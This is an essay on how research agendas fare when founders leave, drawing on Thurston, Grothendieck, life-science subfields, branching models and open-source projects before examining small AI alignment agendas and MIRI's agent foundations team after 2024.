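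In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston wrote that mathematicians were advising one another to avoid foliations because he was solving everything. People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped choosing it, and fairly soon he turned to other interests too. The decline had already begun, so anyone comparing the number of papers before and after he left could easily have blamed his departure for losses his presence had caused.

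He thought the subject still had good questions. He blamed the way he had written his papers, which relied on background that few readers had and mentioned insights without explaining them, so newcomers found the main proofs very hard to learn. He also came to believe that mathematicians want to understand a subject for themselves and get credit for theorems, and that he had left the others too little chance to do either.

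Thurston took a different approach to his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He conjectured that every such space divides into pieces, each with one of a few standard geometries. He sent out notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and concentrated on explaining how he thought. He held back many proofs so that others could find and publish their own. Grigory Perelman proved the full conjecture in 2002, long after Thurston had begun to withdraw from the subject. Thurston regretted not doing more to promote the field, but thought some withdrawal was unavoidable because a mentor who wants to hand over a research direction has to stop thinking about it so hard.

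French mathematicians took up this work but had little direct contact with Thurston. A seminar at Orsay studied his notes on surfaces in 1976–77, but he never attended. Its members got stuck on one step, wrote to him for help and reached a complete answer only after he joined a session in Switzerland in 1978. Even a well-prepared group with the author's notes needed to talk to him, much as the laser builders needed to visit a working laboratory. In 1979 the seminar's members published a book that introduced many younger mathematicians to the subject. Their students found posts across France, and a seminar that some of them started in Strasbourg was still running in 2019. Thurston supervised 33 doctoral students, according to the AMS (2012), and many of them still worked in areas he had influenced.

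Thurston's notes and generosity may have kept the agenda in three-dimensional geometry alive, but that subject also had more left to do. He had solved the main problems about foliations, whereas he left a famous conjecture open in three-dimensional geometry. His account is one man's recollection of two episodes, which is not enough to tell these explanations apart. Mathematicians never abandoned contact geometry, a neighbouring subject in which he also proved striking results, and it is still very active in France. Research on foliations has also revived a little. Gaël Meigniez recently returned to Thurston's ideas and showed that a theorem about foliations of three-dimensional spaces has no counterpart in higher dimensions.

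### Grothendieck's withdrawal

Alexander Grothendieck spent the 1960s rebuilding algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, at the Institut des Hautes Études Scientifiques (IHÉS) near Paris. He resigned in 1970, aged 42, after discovering that the institute took money from the defence ministry and failing to persuade his colleagues to oppose it together. Because this reason had nothing to do with the merits of his programme, his exit looks a little like a natural experiment. But he wrote at about that time that algebraic geometry had been his main interest until recently. He began campaigning for a movement of scientists concerned with human survival, and many colleagues responded with indifference or hostility, according to *Chapter 5. After resigning from the IHES, 1970*, part of a biography.

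His exit is also difficult to date. *Unpublished works*, an introduction to his papers, describes a gradual withdrawal from the institute, then from the mathematical community and finally from society. He kept writing mathematics for about twenty years after resigning, including a 500-page manuscript in 1983 and another long one in 1991, but published neither.

Grothendieck had unintentionally prepared for others to continue his work. He had more ideas than he could develop, so he often left the details to students and colleagues and wrote notes for them to use. He also ran a seminar that many of the leading people in the subject attended, and he and his collaborators published much of the foundations in long treatises. One aim of the programme was to prove the Weil conjectures, which concern how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. Pierre Deligne, who had attended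 the seminar since 1965, completed the proof in the early 1970s. He used Grothendieck's foundations but avoided the unproved conjectures Grothendieck had hoped to use, so the question and the methods survived better than Grothendieck's plan for the proof.

Other students found it harder to continue. A friend later wrote to Grothendieck that most of his students, apart from Deligne, had not really understood him and were at a loss when he left. Training many people does not guarantee that several can take over, and the programme might have looked much weaker without Deligne.

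Work that existed only in notes took longer to appear. *Unpublished Mathematical Texts*, a catalogue of Grothendieck's manuscripts, lists 171 pages of preliminary notes for a further part of his main treatise. He gave them to the mathematician Piotr Blass in 1987, 17 years after leaving the IHÉS. The surviving pages are partly out of order. Blass and a colleague, S. Klasa, typed and revised the notes for publication. Some of the delay may be because few people needed that part of the treatise, but nobody could have continued from the notes until Grothendieck handed them over.

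## Why small communities are more exposed, and how small alignment subfields are

Grothendieck left behind a seminar full of able mathematicians, and one of them finished the proof he had wanted. A founder with three colleagues leaves far fewer people who could continue the work. The best evidence on what happens after a founder's exit comes from the life sciences, a very large profession, but it can still help show what changes in a small community. Much depends on how many people in the subfield belong to the founder's own circle.

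### The collaborator share

In the life-science subfields that Azoulay and colleagues studied, collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers. After a star's death, collaborators' output fell by 20.7% and non-collaborators' output rose by 8.6%, so for every 100 papers, a subfield lost about two from collaborators and gained nearly eight from non-collaborators.

If collaborators write a fraction s of a subfield's papers, the total changes by 0.086 × (1 − s) − 0.207 × s, or 0.086 − 0.293s. This is zero when s is 0.086 / 0.293, or about 29%. If the same two percentages applied, a subfield with a larger collaborator share would shrink.

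Suppose ten papers on mosses come out each year, apart from the botanist's own, and her four collaborators write eight of them. After her death, her collaborators' output falls to 6.3 papers a year and everyone else's rises to 2.2, so the total falls by 15%, to 8.5. To keep the total at ten, non-collaborators would have to write 83% more papers, but they write only 8.6% more.

The table shows how the change in the total depends on the collaborator share and on how strongly outsiders respond. The last column uses 22.4%, the largest response in any group of subfields that Azoulay and colleagues compared.

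| Collaborator share | Outsiders write no more | Outsiders write 8.6% more | Outsiders write 22.4% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | −2% | +5% | +18% |
| 30% | −6% | 0% | +9% |
| 50% | −10% | −6% | +1% |
| 80% | −17% | −15% | −12% |

At a share of 80%, there are so few outsiders that their response hardly matters. These figures also leave out the loss of the founder's own papers, which makes the decline worse because those papers can be a large part of the work in a small subfield. If the botanist wrote 40% of all the moss papers, her colleagues another 40% and everyone else 20%, the same percentages would cut the total by almost half.

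All this is an illustration, not a forecast, and the estimates are uncertain. Their margins of error allow a fall of 11% to 29% among collaborators and a rise of 2.5% to 15% among the others. Taking the extremes together, the break-even share of collaborators could be as low as 8% or as high as 57%. At a share of 80%, the total would still fall, by between 6% and 23%.

The bigger doubt is whether the percentages apply to small subfields at all. The median subfield in the study had 58 papers when its star died, only five of them from collaborators, so the study has little data on subfields where collaborators write nearly everything. The average collaborator in the life sciences also had a loose tie to the star and other work to go back to, whereas the botanist's colleagues work on mosses full time. They might lose much more than 20.7%, because she raised the money for all of them, or less,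 because they aren't known for work on anything else.

The figure for outsiders is even harder to transfer, because it is a percentage of what non-collaborators were already writing. If they were writing one paper a year between them, an 8.6% rise would mean one extra paper about every twelve years, but a single newcomer with a grant might double or triple their output. The number of newcomers probably depends on how many people work on neighbouring problems and could move across. American medical schools have a great many such people, but a subfield built on unusual assumptions may have hardly any.

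### A model of succession

The main danger for a very small group is that everyone happens to leave, and percentages don't show this either. In the 1870s Francis Galton and Henry Watson calculated how often a family name disappears because the men who carry it have no sons, and the same mathematics applies to researchers who train successors.

Suppose that each researcher on an agenda brings in a random number of successors before leaving, and that each successor later does the same. Let the number follow a Poisson distribution with mean m, so that the probability of exactly k successors is e^(−m) m^k / k!. Let q be the probability that one researcher's line eventually dies out. If the researcher has k successors, the line dies out only if all k of their lines do, which has probability q^k. Averaging over all possible values of k gives

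q = exp(m(q − 1)).

q = 1 always solves this equation. If m is 1 or less, it is the only solution, and the line is certain to die out. If m is greater than 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the correct one. It is about 0.42 for m = 1.5 and about 0.69 for m = 1.2. An agenda with n independent researchers dies out only if every line does, which has probability q^n.

| Average number of successors (m) | One researcher | Three researchers | Ten researchers |
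|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 | 69% | 32% | 2% |
| 1.5 | 42% | 7% | under 0.1% |

An agenda can end through bad luck even if its researchers more than replace themselves. The risk is large for an agenda with one researcher and small for one with ten. If researchers left an average of 1.2 successors each, an agenda would grow by 20% per generation on average, but one that started with three people would still have about a one in three chance of eventually dying out.

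An agenda that is certain to die out may still take a long time to do so. With m exactly 1, three researchers have a 5% chance of leaving no successors, and the agenda has only a 39% chance of ending within five generations. If a generation lasts five years, most such agendas would still have somebody working on them 25 years later. Their eventual end would look unconnected with the founder, although the founder's departure might have caused it. A founder who attracts students and money probably raises m for the whole group, so their departure could lower it from 1.5 to below 1 without immediately changing the number of people.

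The model leaves out two things that work in opposite directions. Researchers can join an agenda without being anyone's successor, as when a stranger finds an old paper, so a line that has died out can start again, as invariant theory did. But a subfield with money for only five posts cannot keep growing, and once the posts are full, its members on average at most replace themselves. It can still last a long time, but a run of departures could end it at any point. This may be one reason permanent posts matter so much in Mullins's account of how specialties form.

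### Shared employers and funders

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each researcher's outcome is independent of the others'. This is rarely true in a small community, where members often work for the same organisation, depend on grants from the same funder and got their positions through the same founder.

Suppose the three researchers with m = 1.5 work at one institute, which has a 20% chance of closing their programme before any of them has trained a successor. The agenda then dies out with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.07, or about 26%, instead of 7%. If they work at three separate institutes, each with its own 20% chance of closing the programme, each researcher faces the same risk as before, but the agenda dies out only if all three lines end, which has a probability of about 15%.

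The difference grows with the number of people. With ten researchers at one institute, the risk stays at 20%, however well they train their students. With ten researchers at ten institutes, it is about 0.2%. If everyone depends on one decision, hiring more people protects an agenda much less than it seems to. Ten people in ten cities also depend on one decision if one funder pays all their salaries.

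This overstates the damage in one respect, because people who lose their posts can sometimes find new ones and continue their work. But when a programme closes, its members all look for new posts at the same time, and they may have lost the same advocate. Those who work on an unusual subject also have few other possible employers. The founder's departure can itself cause everyone to lose their posts at once, if the funder was really supporting the founder.

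### Open-source projects that lose their main developers

Volunteer software projects give some idea of how often a small group recovers from losing key members. Anyone can read and copy an open-source program's code, but usually only a few people understand it well enough to maintain it. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave it in serious trouble, named after the idea that a truck might run them over.

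Guilherme Avelino and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, used each file's history to decide who counted as its authors. They then removed the developers who had written the most, one by one, until more than half of the files had no author left. In 65% of the 133 popular projects they examined, removing one or two people was enough. Such a project may have many other contributors, so counting them would make it look much safer than it is.

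In a later paper, *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019), Avelino and colleagues studied what happens when those main developers leave. Of 1,932 popular projects on GitHub, a site that hosts code, 315 had lost all of their main developers. New main developers took over 128 of these (41%), and those projects survived. In a survey of the people who took over, most said they had known the project was at risk when they started contributing, and their main motive was that they used the software themselves. The greatest obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the official copy of the code.

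Most of the projects therefore did not recover, although their code was public and thousands of people could have continued it. Obscure projects probably do worse, because fewer users need them to work. Some of the 315 may also have been finished or out of date, which would explain why the developers left and why nobody replaced them. The same difficulty arises with founders who change topic.

Research agendas differ from software in ways that could help or harm them. A program either runs or fails, so a newcomer can tell fairly soon whether a repair has worked, but a newcomer to a theoretical agenda may need a year to find out whether an idea is any good. Successors probably have the same motive in both cases, though. People who use an agenda's methods or results every week would notice if it stopped and could take it over, while an agenda used only by its own members has no such supply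 of successors. Research also has an equivalent of the permission that new maintainers struggled to get, such as access to a founder's unpublished notes or an introduction to the funder.

### Narrow attention and sudden decline

A subfield can publish steadily and receive many citations while most of the attention comes from a small circle. In *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, Donghyun Kang and colleagues tested whether such concentrated attention makes a sudden decline more likely. They used the same biomedical subfields as the work on star scientists' deaths, following 28,504 of them up to 2019, with nearly 1.9 million papers and more than 80 million citations.

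They first built two maps of biomedical research. One places papers close together if they cover similar subjects, and the other if their authors have worked together, directly or through others. For every year and subfield, they measured how far away the citing papers were on each map. If most citations come from the authors' collaborators and their collaborators' collaborators, social diffusion is low, even if there are many citations.

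Kang and colleagues compared each subfield's citations in a given year with those two years earlier, and scaled the change by how much the subfield's citations usually varied. They counted a change as a collapse if it was in the lowest 0.5% of all changes, including rises, and the subfield did not recover. By this test, 4,480 subfields, or about 16%, collapsed at some point.

A fall in social diffusion from one standard deviation above the average to one below it raised the odds of a collapse by 74% (margin of error 44% to 111%), after controlling for the subfield's size, age, growth and citations. Collapses happen roughly once in every 300 years of a subfield's life, so even with the higher odds a collapse in any single year is unlikely, but the difference adds up over two or three decades.

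Kang and colleagues suggest that close groups share assumptions, methods and sometimes materials, so their findings are less likely to hold up when outsiders try to reproduce them. Kang's main example is research on regrowing heart muscle with stem cells. Piero Anversa's group reported around the turn of the century that this was possible, and its papers quickly attracted many citations, mostly from researchers close to the group. Anversa and his collaborators also sat on editorial boards and grant panels. Other laboratories could not reproduce the results, and journals eventually retracted more than 30 papers. Citations to the whole subfield fell, which hurt researchers who had studied the problem more carefully.

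Misconduct on that scale is unusual, but subfields dominated by one star were also more likely to collapse. On average, stars had written about 15% of the papers in their subfields. Based on Kang and colleagues' estimates, a subfield with that share had about a 16% chance of collapsing at some point, compared with about 22% where the star had written half of the papers. Collapse was also slightly more common where the star's collaborators had a larger share of the funding, rising from 15% where they had none to 18% where they had all of it. These two comparisons do not adjust for the subfield's size or age, so they are weaker evidence than the result for social diffusion.

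The star's death did not significantly predict collapse once the other factors were in the model, which fits the earlier finding that subfields recover fairly well from deaths. In these data, dependence on a star seems to matter because it narrows the audience while the star is alive, and the subfield can then decline whether or not the star dies or leaves.

How much weight social diffusion deserves depends on how Kang and colleagues defined the subfields. As a check, they chose each subfield's papers from their own map of subjects instead of PubMed's list of related articles. Low social diffusion then raised the odds of a collapse by only about 27%, while low diffusion across subjects raised them by about 68%, compared with about 50% in the main analysis. A narrow audience is a bad sign in both versions, but it is uncertain whether it matters more that the readers know one another or that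 they work on the same subject. Chubin's warning about the boundaries of specialties applies here too.

More than 80% of the collapsed subfields also went on to produce papers that acknowledged new grants, with a median of six grants. Successors could therefore keep their funding for years after other scientists had lost interest, and take it as a sign that the subfield was healthy. But researchers who published in a subfield shortly before it collapsed wrote about three fewer papers than early entrants, measured five years after the collapse, and nearly five fewer after ten years. Part of this gap may exist because late entrants were younger or less established, since they were compared with earlier entrants to the same subfields and not with late entrants to subfields that survived.

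Small agendas often begin with low social diffusion because at first nobody outside the group has a reason to cite them. Kang and colleagues accept that small, dense networks may be essential for starting risky projects, many of which will fail. A narrow audience is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a two-year-old agenda, though a more serious one after ten years.

### Counting the people in alignment subfields

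Technical AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment, had roughly 600 full-time researchers in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022. The true number may be higher, since many organisations do some safety work alongside other things. Even so, the field is no larger than one large university faculty, and its members work on dozens of agendas.

The most detailed head counts come from the research consultancy Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in a yearly series. The review sorts a year's work into agendas and, for most of them, lists some of the people involved, the funders and an estimated number of full-time equivalents. Two people who each spend half their time on an agenda count as one full-time equivalent.

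*Methodology* says the review covers public work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. The team gathered more than 3,000 links from paper archives, forums, newsletters and conference pages, including all the papers of about 120 safety researchers. It used a language model to discard irrelevant links, then went through the rest by hand. The review includes about 700 links across roughly 70 agendas. The team asked ten friends in the field to read the draft and 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best. It also contacted people from most of the agendas that seemed to have produced nothing.

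The team collected papers carefully but does not explain how it estimated the number of people. Its members were not specialists in most of the agendas and spent only about two hours on each entry, so the numbers are best read as informed guesses. The same person can also appear under several agendas, and the lower ends of the estimates add up to well over 1,000, more than the rough count for the whole field. Part of the excess comes from one entry, the everyday adjustment of models that large companies do after the first stage of training. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people do this work, many of whom might not call themselves safety researchers.

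The review's entries also don't always correspond to a founder's programme. The team grouped work by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and calls the company work just mentioned "enormous, leaderless and unselfconscious". It describes the 2025 edition as "less charisma-based and more about solution type" than the one before. An agenda can therefore disappear from the list because its work now falls under another heading, so comparing one year's list with the next would be a poor way to tell which agendas had outlived their founders.

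### The smallest agendas

The range of sizes is very wide. Besides the company work, Arb Research estimates 100 to 200 people for reverse engineering, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a trained network, and more than 100 for safeguards that block harmful requests and outputs. Four of the agendas have an estimate of five people or fewer:

| Agenda | Aim | Estimated full-time equivalents | Funders listed |
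|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and AI systems and defines when two agents are aligned | 3 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, ARIA, UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving |
| Human inductive biases | Finding what AI systems and human brains have in common when they learn, so that AI systems might learn honesty and trust as people do | 4 | Google DeepMind, academic groups |
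| Brainlike-AGI safety | Finding the brain circuits behind social and moral instincts, and perhaps adapting them for AI | 1–5 | Astera Institute |
| Aligning to context | Fitting AI systems to roles in human practices and institutions instead of to separately stated goals | 5 | ARIA, OpenAI, Survival and Flourishing Fund |

ARIA is a British government agency for speculative research, and Coefficient Giving is the large American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy.

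At least nine other agendas are estimated to have 1 to 10 people. These include tiling agents, which studies how an AI system could modify itself while keeping its goals; natural abstractions, a theory of how different minds come to use the same concepts; and heuristic explanations, which aims to predict when a network will behave in extreme ways. Two more are estimated to have 2 to 20. At least fourteen of the roughly 70 agendas could therefore have fewer than five full-time researchers, and half of those fourteen are in the review's section on theory.

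A range of 1 to 10 covers very different situations. In the branching model, with an average of 1.2 successors, one researcher's agenda has a 69% chance of dying out, while an agenda with ten independent researchers has a 2% chance. The number of people who could take over would also be more useful for predicting succession than the number of hours they work. An agenda with five people who each spend a fifth of their time on it may be safer than an agenda with one full-time researcher, although both have one full-time equivalent.

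The list of names helps a little with this, though the team gives only "some names" for each agenda. It names only Steve Byrnes for brainlike-AGI safety and only Abram Demski for tiling agents. But several papers listed under brainlike-AGI safety are by other people, including Seth Herd, and Eli Sennesh with Maxwell Ramstead, so at least some of its questions already interest people the review does not name as members. The total is also little help in judging whether those people would continue without Byrnes, or whether they were pursuing their own plans that happened to overlap.

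The same people often support more than one theoretical agenda. The review lists Demski under agent foundations and tiling agents, Sam Eisenstat under agent foundations and natural abstractions, and John Wentworth and David Lorell under natural abstractions and work aimed at proving how powerful AI systems will behave. If Demski or Wentworth changed topic, two agendas would each lose a leading member, which the separate head counts don't show. The review doesn't estimate how many people work on agent foundations, but it names eight.

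Agendas also share funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and ARIA each support two of the four agendas in the table, and Coefficient Giving supports work on many of the larger agendas. The learning-theoretic agenda has the fewest people of any agenda with a single headcount figure, but it has four funders, so it could probably survive losing one. Brainlike-AGI safety has one listed funder and one named researcher. The review lists no funder for tiling agents or natural abstractions, so we can't tell from it how many separate decisions keep them going.

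According to *Methodology*, technical AI safety is growing by around 20% a year, which would double the field in about four years. This growth helps small agendas if some of the newcomers choose them, but the newcomers might mostly go to subjects with large teams, regular jobs and quick results. In the branching model, the average for a whole field can be far above 1 while the average for a particular agenda is below 1. No published count follows the same small agendas for long enough to show which is happening.

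Alignment subfields have one advantage over the mathematics of invariants around 1950. They border on machine learning, which has a very large number of researchers who could move in, as people from neighbouring subfields did after the deaths of life scientists. The review already lists, under natural abstractions, work by academics outside the core group, such as a paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on whether different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. This advantage is probably greatest for agendas that involve experiments on ordinary AI models. A newcomer to the learning-theoretic agenda first has to master mathematics that its few members developed for it, and an established learning theorist could find many easier subjects to work on.

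## Agent foundations after MIRI stopped supporting it

Agent foundations is the best-documented case of a small alignment agenda losing its founders' support. In June 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that it was parting with its agent foundations team, because the two people who had set up the team no longer expected the work to produce useful results in time. Members of the team and people around it have since written openly about what they did next and who funded it.

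### Trusting a successor

Agent foundations researchers try to define ideas such as agency, belief and optimisation precisely enough to prove theorems about them. They hope these theorems will eventually help people decide when a very capable AI system is safe to rely on.

Tiling is one of the agenda's oldest problems. Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) describes it as the question of when agents that can modify themselves will preserve certain desirable properties. For example, an AI system that keeps a company's accounts honestly might find a change to its own code that would make it much more capable. Before making the change, it has to judge whether the new version, which will be cleverer than it is, would still be honest. Demski, who worked on the MIRI team, told a reader that tiling differs from accurate copying, because a successor could change almost everything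 except the properties that matter for safety. The hard part is trusting something too intelligent to predict in detail, which is possible only on general grounds, such as understanding its goals.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical obstacle to a system approving its own successor. Suppose the accounting system acts only after proving from its axioms that an action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule with the same axioms. To approve the successor, the system must prove in advance that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. But according to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, such a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. It would have to prove every future action of its successor safe before building it, which defeats the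 purpose of a cleverer successor. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only one with still weaker axioms.

Some agents would also want to become a different kind of agent. Suppose a driver finds someone stranded in the desert and will give him a lift only if she expects him to pay her when they reach town. If he makes each decision afresh, he will have no reason to pay once he arrives, so the driver leaves without him. He would do better as someone who keeps promises, so he would change how he makes decisions if he could. Updateless decision theory tries to avoid this problem by having an agent follow the policy it would have chosen at the outset. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* invited volunteers to develop theories of this kind and try to prove that they tile.

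Demski now applies the same ideas to people. He models human and AI progress as two logical inductors and asks when one should trust the other, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. A logical inductor, which MIRI researchers introduced in 2016, is an idealised reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove them, and keeps improving those probabilities.

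### Eleven years at MIRI

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the founders aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building a community of people interested in the risks of AI, and made agent foundations its main focus only in 2013.

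MIRI's agent foundations team was always small, averaging around four researchers with public work in the decade to about 2021. Almost all of its members changed around 2014 and again around 2017, when Scott Garrabrant became its leading researcher. The newcomers returned to much the same subject each time, perhaps because anyone who studies agents in general runs into it. The agenda had therefore already survived two changes of research leader, but with MIRI's support both times.

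In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort from agent foundations to new research directions that needed more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who led MIRI with Yudkowsky, wrote that the new research had "largely failed", meaning that neither of them had enough hope in it to continue. For the next two years MIRI supported both programmes on a smaller scale while it looked for a better plan. The agent foundations team went remote, and MIRI made no effort to expand it. By 2023 neither Soares nor Yudkowsky was working regularly on a technical research agenda of his own.

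MIRI's 2024 strategy put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that the alignment field as a whole could make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, and had become more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should find ways to make themselves more intelligent before attempting any technical alignment.

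One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength over the longer term, and that its experience in agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

### The parting

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* promised continued support for "various technical research programs". In its 14 June newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up and "sponsored" the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which an established charity receives and administers a group's donations.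 They praised the team's work but decided against both options.

MIRI could have afforded to keep its agent foundations team. MIRI (2024) reported in December that it expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years. But it did not know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research would pay for its new work.

Soares and Yudkowsky changed topic and partly rejected the agenda, but they objected mainly that time was short. MIRI's announcement did not suggest that the team had asked the wrong questions. One reader therefore asked why an organisation campaigning for a pause would drop research that people could finish during one. A MIRI employee replied that the leadership lacked enough "aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though the employee personally thought the world was better off with it. MIRI still sponsored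 other alignment work. *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* confirmed in 2026 that it had never stopped, though alignment research had become a much smaller part of what it did.

The founders who withdrew had supported the research more than they had done it day to day, unlike the typical leader of the small groups Mullins described. Agent foundations lost its organisers and salaries, but the people who best understood the mathematics wanted to continue. This should have made the agenda easier to save than most.

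### Continuing without an employer

Demski was out of work for more than a month before he wrote about it. He said that the discussions before MIRI's decision, and then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in 2024. Several people inside and outside MIRI advised him to continue roughly the same work. He opened an account on Patreon, where readers could pay him small monthly sums, and became an unpaid mentor at AI Safety Camp, a part-time volunteer programme that asked for ten hours a week.

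Demski's position improved the following year. His *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026) reports that grants and donations covered 2025 and 2026, and that he had begun raising money for 2027. Two of his four volunteers at the camp, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became co-authors of a paper he had drafted in 2024, and the group kept meeting weekly after the camp ended. In that paper, self-modifying actions were a special class whose effects the agent knew for certain. A paper the next year allowed any action to carry some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. This is more realistic, and he considers it an incremental improvement. He puts most of his hope in *Condensation*, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat.

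Much of the money for theoretical work of this kind came from one person. The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs a process in which a panel advises Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, on his donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists these grants for agent foundations and closely related theory:

| Recipient | Work | Recommended grant |
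|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | Agent foundations | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | Natural abstractions | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), two grants | Agent foundations | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | Natural abstractions | $230,000 |
| James Payor | Independent theoretical research | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | Learning-theoretic agenda | $140,000 |

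Together they total about $1.67 million, just under 5% of the $34.33 million the panel recommended that year. MIRI was to receive almost as much, though most of its grant depended on matching donations from others. MIRI was also to receive half of Eisenstat's grant on his behalf, so it was handling money for agent foundations a year after deciding not to be the team's fiscal sponsor. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were two of the panel's twelve members. The list does not give each member's recommendations, so it is impossible to tell whether Soares favoured or opposed the agenda.

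The researchers therefore became independent of MIRI, but their funding was still linked. They worked under several names, and five of the six recipients in the table received their money entirely through charities other than MIRI, but a change of mind by Tallinn could affect all six. The earlier model of succession suggests that this arrangement protects an agenda much less than the number of recipients implies.

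Other groups were working on neighbouring problems. When MIRI moved away from mathematical research, the Israeli non-profit ALTER (2024) reported that its American sister project had hired researchers, including Alex Appel, for the learning-theoretic agenda. *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes the plans of someone who had worked on the subject independently since early 2022 and compared the work's stage to the start of a doctorate. Duleba, the communications manager who presented MIRI's new strategy in 2024, left the organisation around the beginning of 2026 and now studies natural abstractions full time with Wentworth.

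Researchers in these groups meet at conferences run by the organisation Iliad. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for the third conference, a five-day meeting for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026.

### The search for a new home

Some people thought from the start that the split would help agent foundations. One supporter wrote an open letter against MIRI's decision but never published it, because talking to the team convinced them that the research would be better off in its own institution. The researchers could then raise their own money and set their own agendas, instead of being part of an organisation that had little hope for their work. Someone else pointed out that funders who disliked MIRI's politics might now pay for the mathematics.

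The supporter was already helping the researchers look for a fiscal sponsor, but reported that the researchers had not agreed on a leader or a shared agenda. Others thought they shouldn't try to agree, and that an umbrella organisation for people pursuing their own ideas would be enough. AFFINE now looks something like that. MATS lists Demski as an AFFINE research scientist, and a separate charity, Ashgro, receives AFFINE's grants.

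In 2026 AFFINE's main public activity was a month-long seminar for newcomers. *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) proposed bringing about 35 people to a chateau in the Czech countryside for $179,520. The organisers wanted $1.6 million to follow it with a year-long fellowship for about ten of them, and estimated that a minimal version would need $60,000 beyond the cost of the seminar. In February a private funder paid for the seminar but not the fellowship.

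Johannes Mayer, an alignment researcher who later joined the seminar as a mentor, objected that the proposal did not explain how to teach people to keep working when there is no obvious next step. When he had tried to teach alignment research, he found that people escaped into studying existing work, because learning linear algebra is hard but the path is clear. Mateusz Bagiński, who created the seminar, replied that the first three months were for understanding the problem and that research skills would come mostly in the rest of the year. AFFINE had money only for the first month, before most of the research training was due to begin.

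Thirty people attended the seminar, held in a chateau from late April to late May. *AFFINE A Retrospective* reports that participants kept trying to guess what output the organisers secretly wanted, and one recalled a compulsory session halfway through at which the organisers told everyone to stop. Because good mentors are scarce, the participants mostly taught one another, using an app that showed who could explain which topic. On average they rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their understanding of alignment at 8.6. The organisers warned against taking these numbers seriously. High ratings are weak evidence that anyone will still be working on agent foundations in five years, and some of the participants had come to prepare for work in governance or public communication.

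In mid-2026 AFFINE asked on the website Manifund for enough money to pay its three core organisers the minimum wage for two months while they planned a second seminar for January. Manifund records a donation of $10,000. The organisers hope eventually to build a hub that supports several research organisations. The argument for independence may still prove right, since a host that doubts the research can harm it, and the researchers have found more money than they had in August 2024. But the benefits the supporter expected from an institution of their own depended on somebody building and paying for one, and after two years the researchers had far smaller reserves and far fewer staff than MIRI.

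### How much has survived

A small number of people still work on the agenda. Demski and Eisenstat both had funding after leaving MIRI, and there are early signs of a second generation of researchers. Bagiński learned the subject in 2024 from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another former MIRI researcher, and two years later organised teaching for thirty others. AFFINE listed Rapoport, one of Demski's volunteers from the previous year, among the seminar's planned mentors. For 2025, Arb Research's Shallow Review lists ten papers under agent foundations and four under tiling agents. There is no comparable count from before MIRI stopped supporting the agenda, so these figures cannot show whether output has fallen.

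The research questions have survived best. Demski still asks when an agent can trust its successor, and Eisenstat's work on concepts continues a shift towards abstraction that began while the team was at MIRI. The methods have also lasted, at least among people who join. On the MATS page, Demski asks applicants to be able to write proofs and prefers those who know updateless decision theory and, less importantly, logical induction. Demski describes a good fit as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill, which must rule out most of the people who might otherwise join.

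Of the four measures, agent foundations does worst on use of its results by outsiders. Most of the people who use them attend the same meetings and apply to the same funder. Demski expects useful advice for engineers only if the main research goes well. In the meantime, he has started guessing what that advice would be so that people can test the guesses on current AI systems, and he has found somebody interested in running experiments. If the experiments worked, researchers outside the group would have a reason to care whether the agenda continued.

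### Too hard, or never properly tried?

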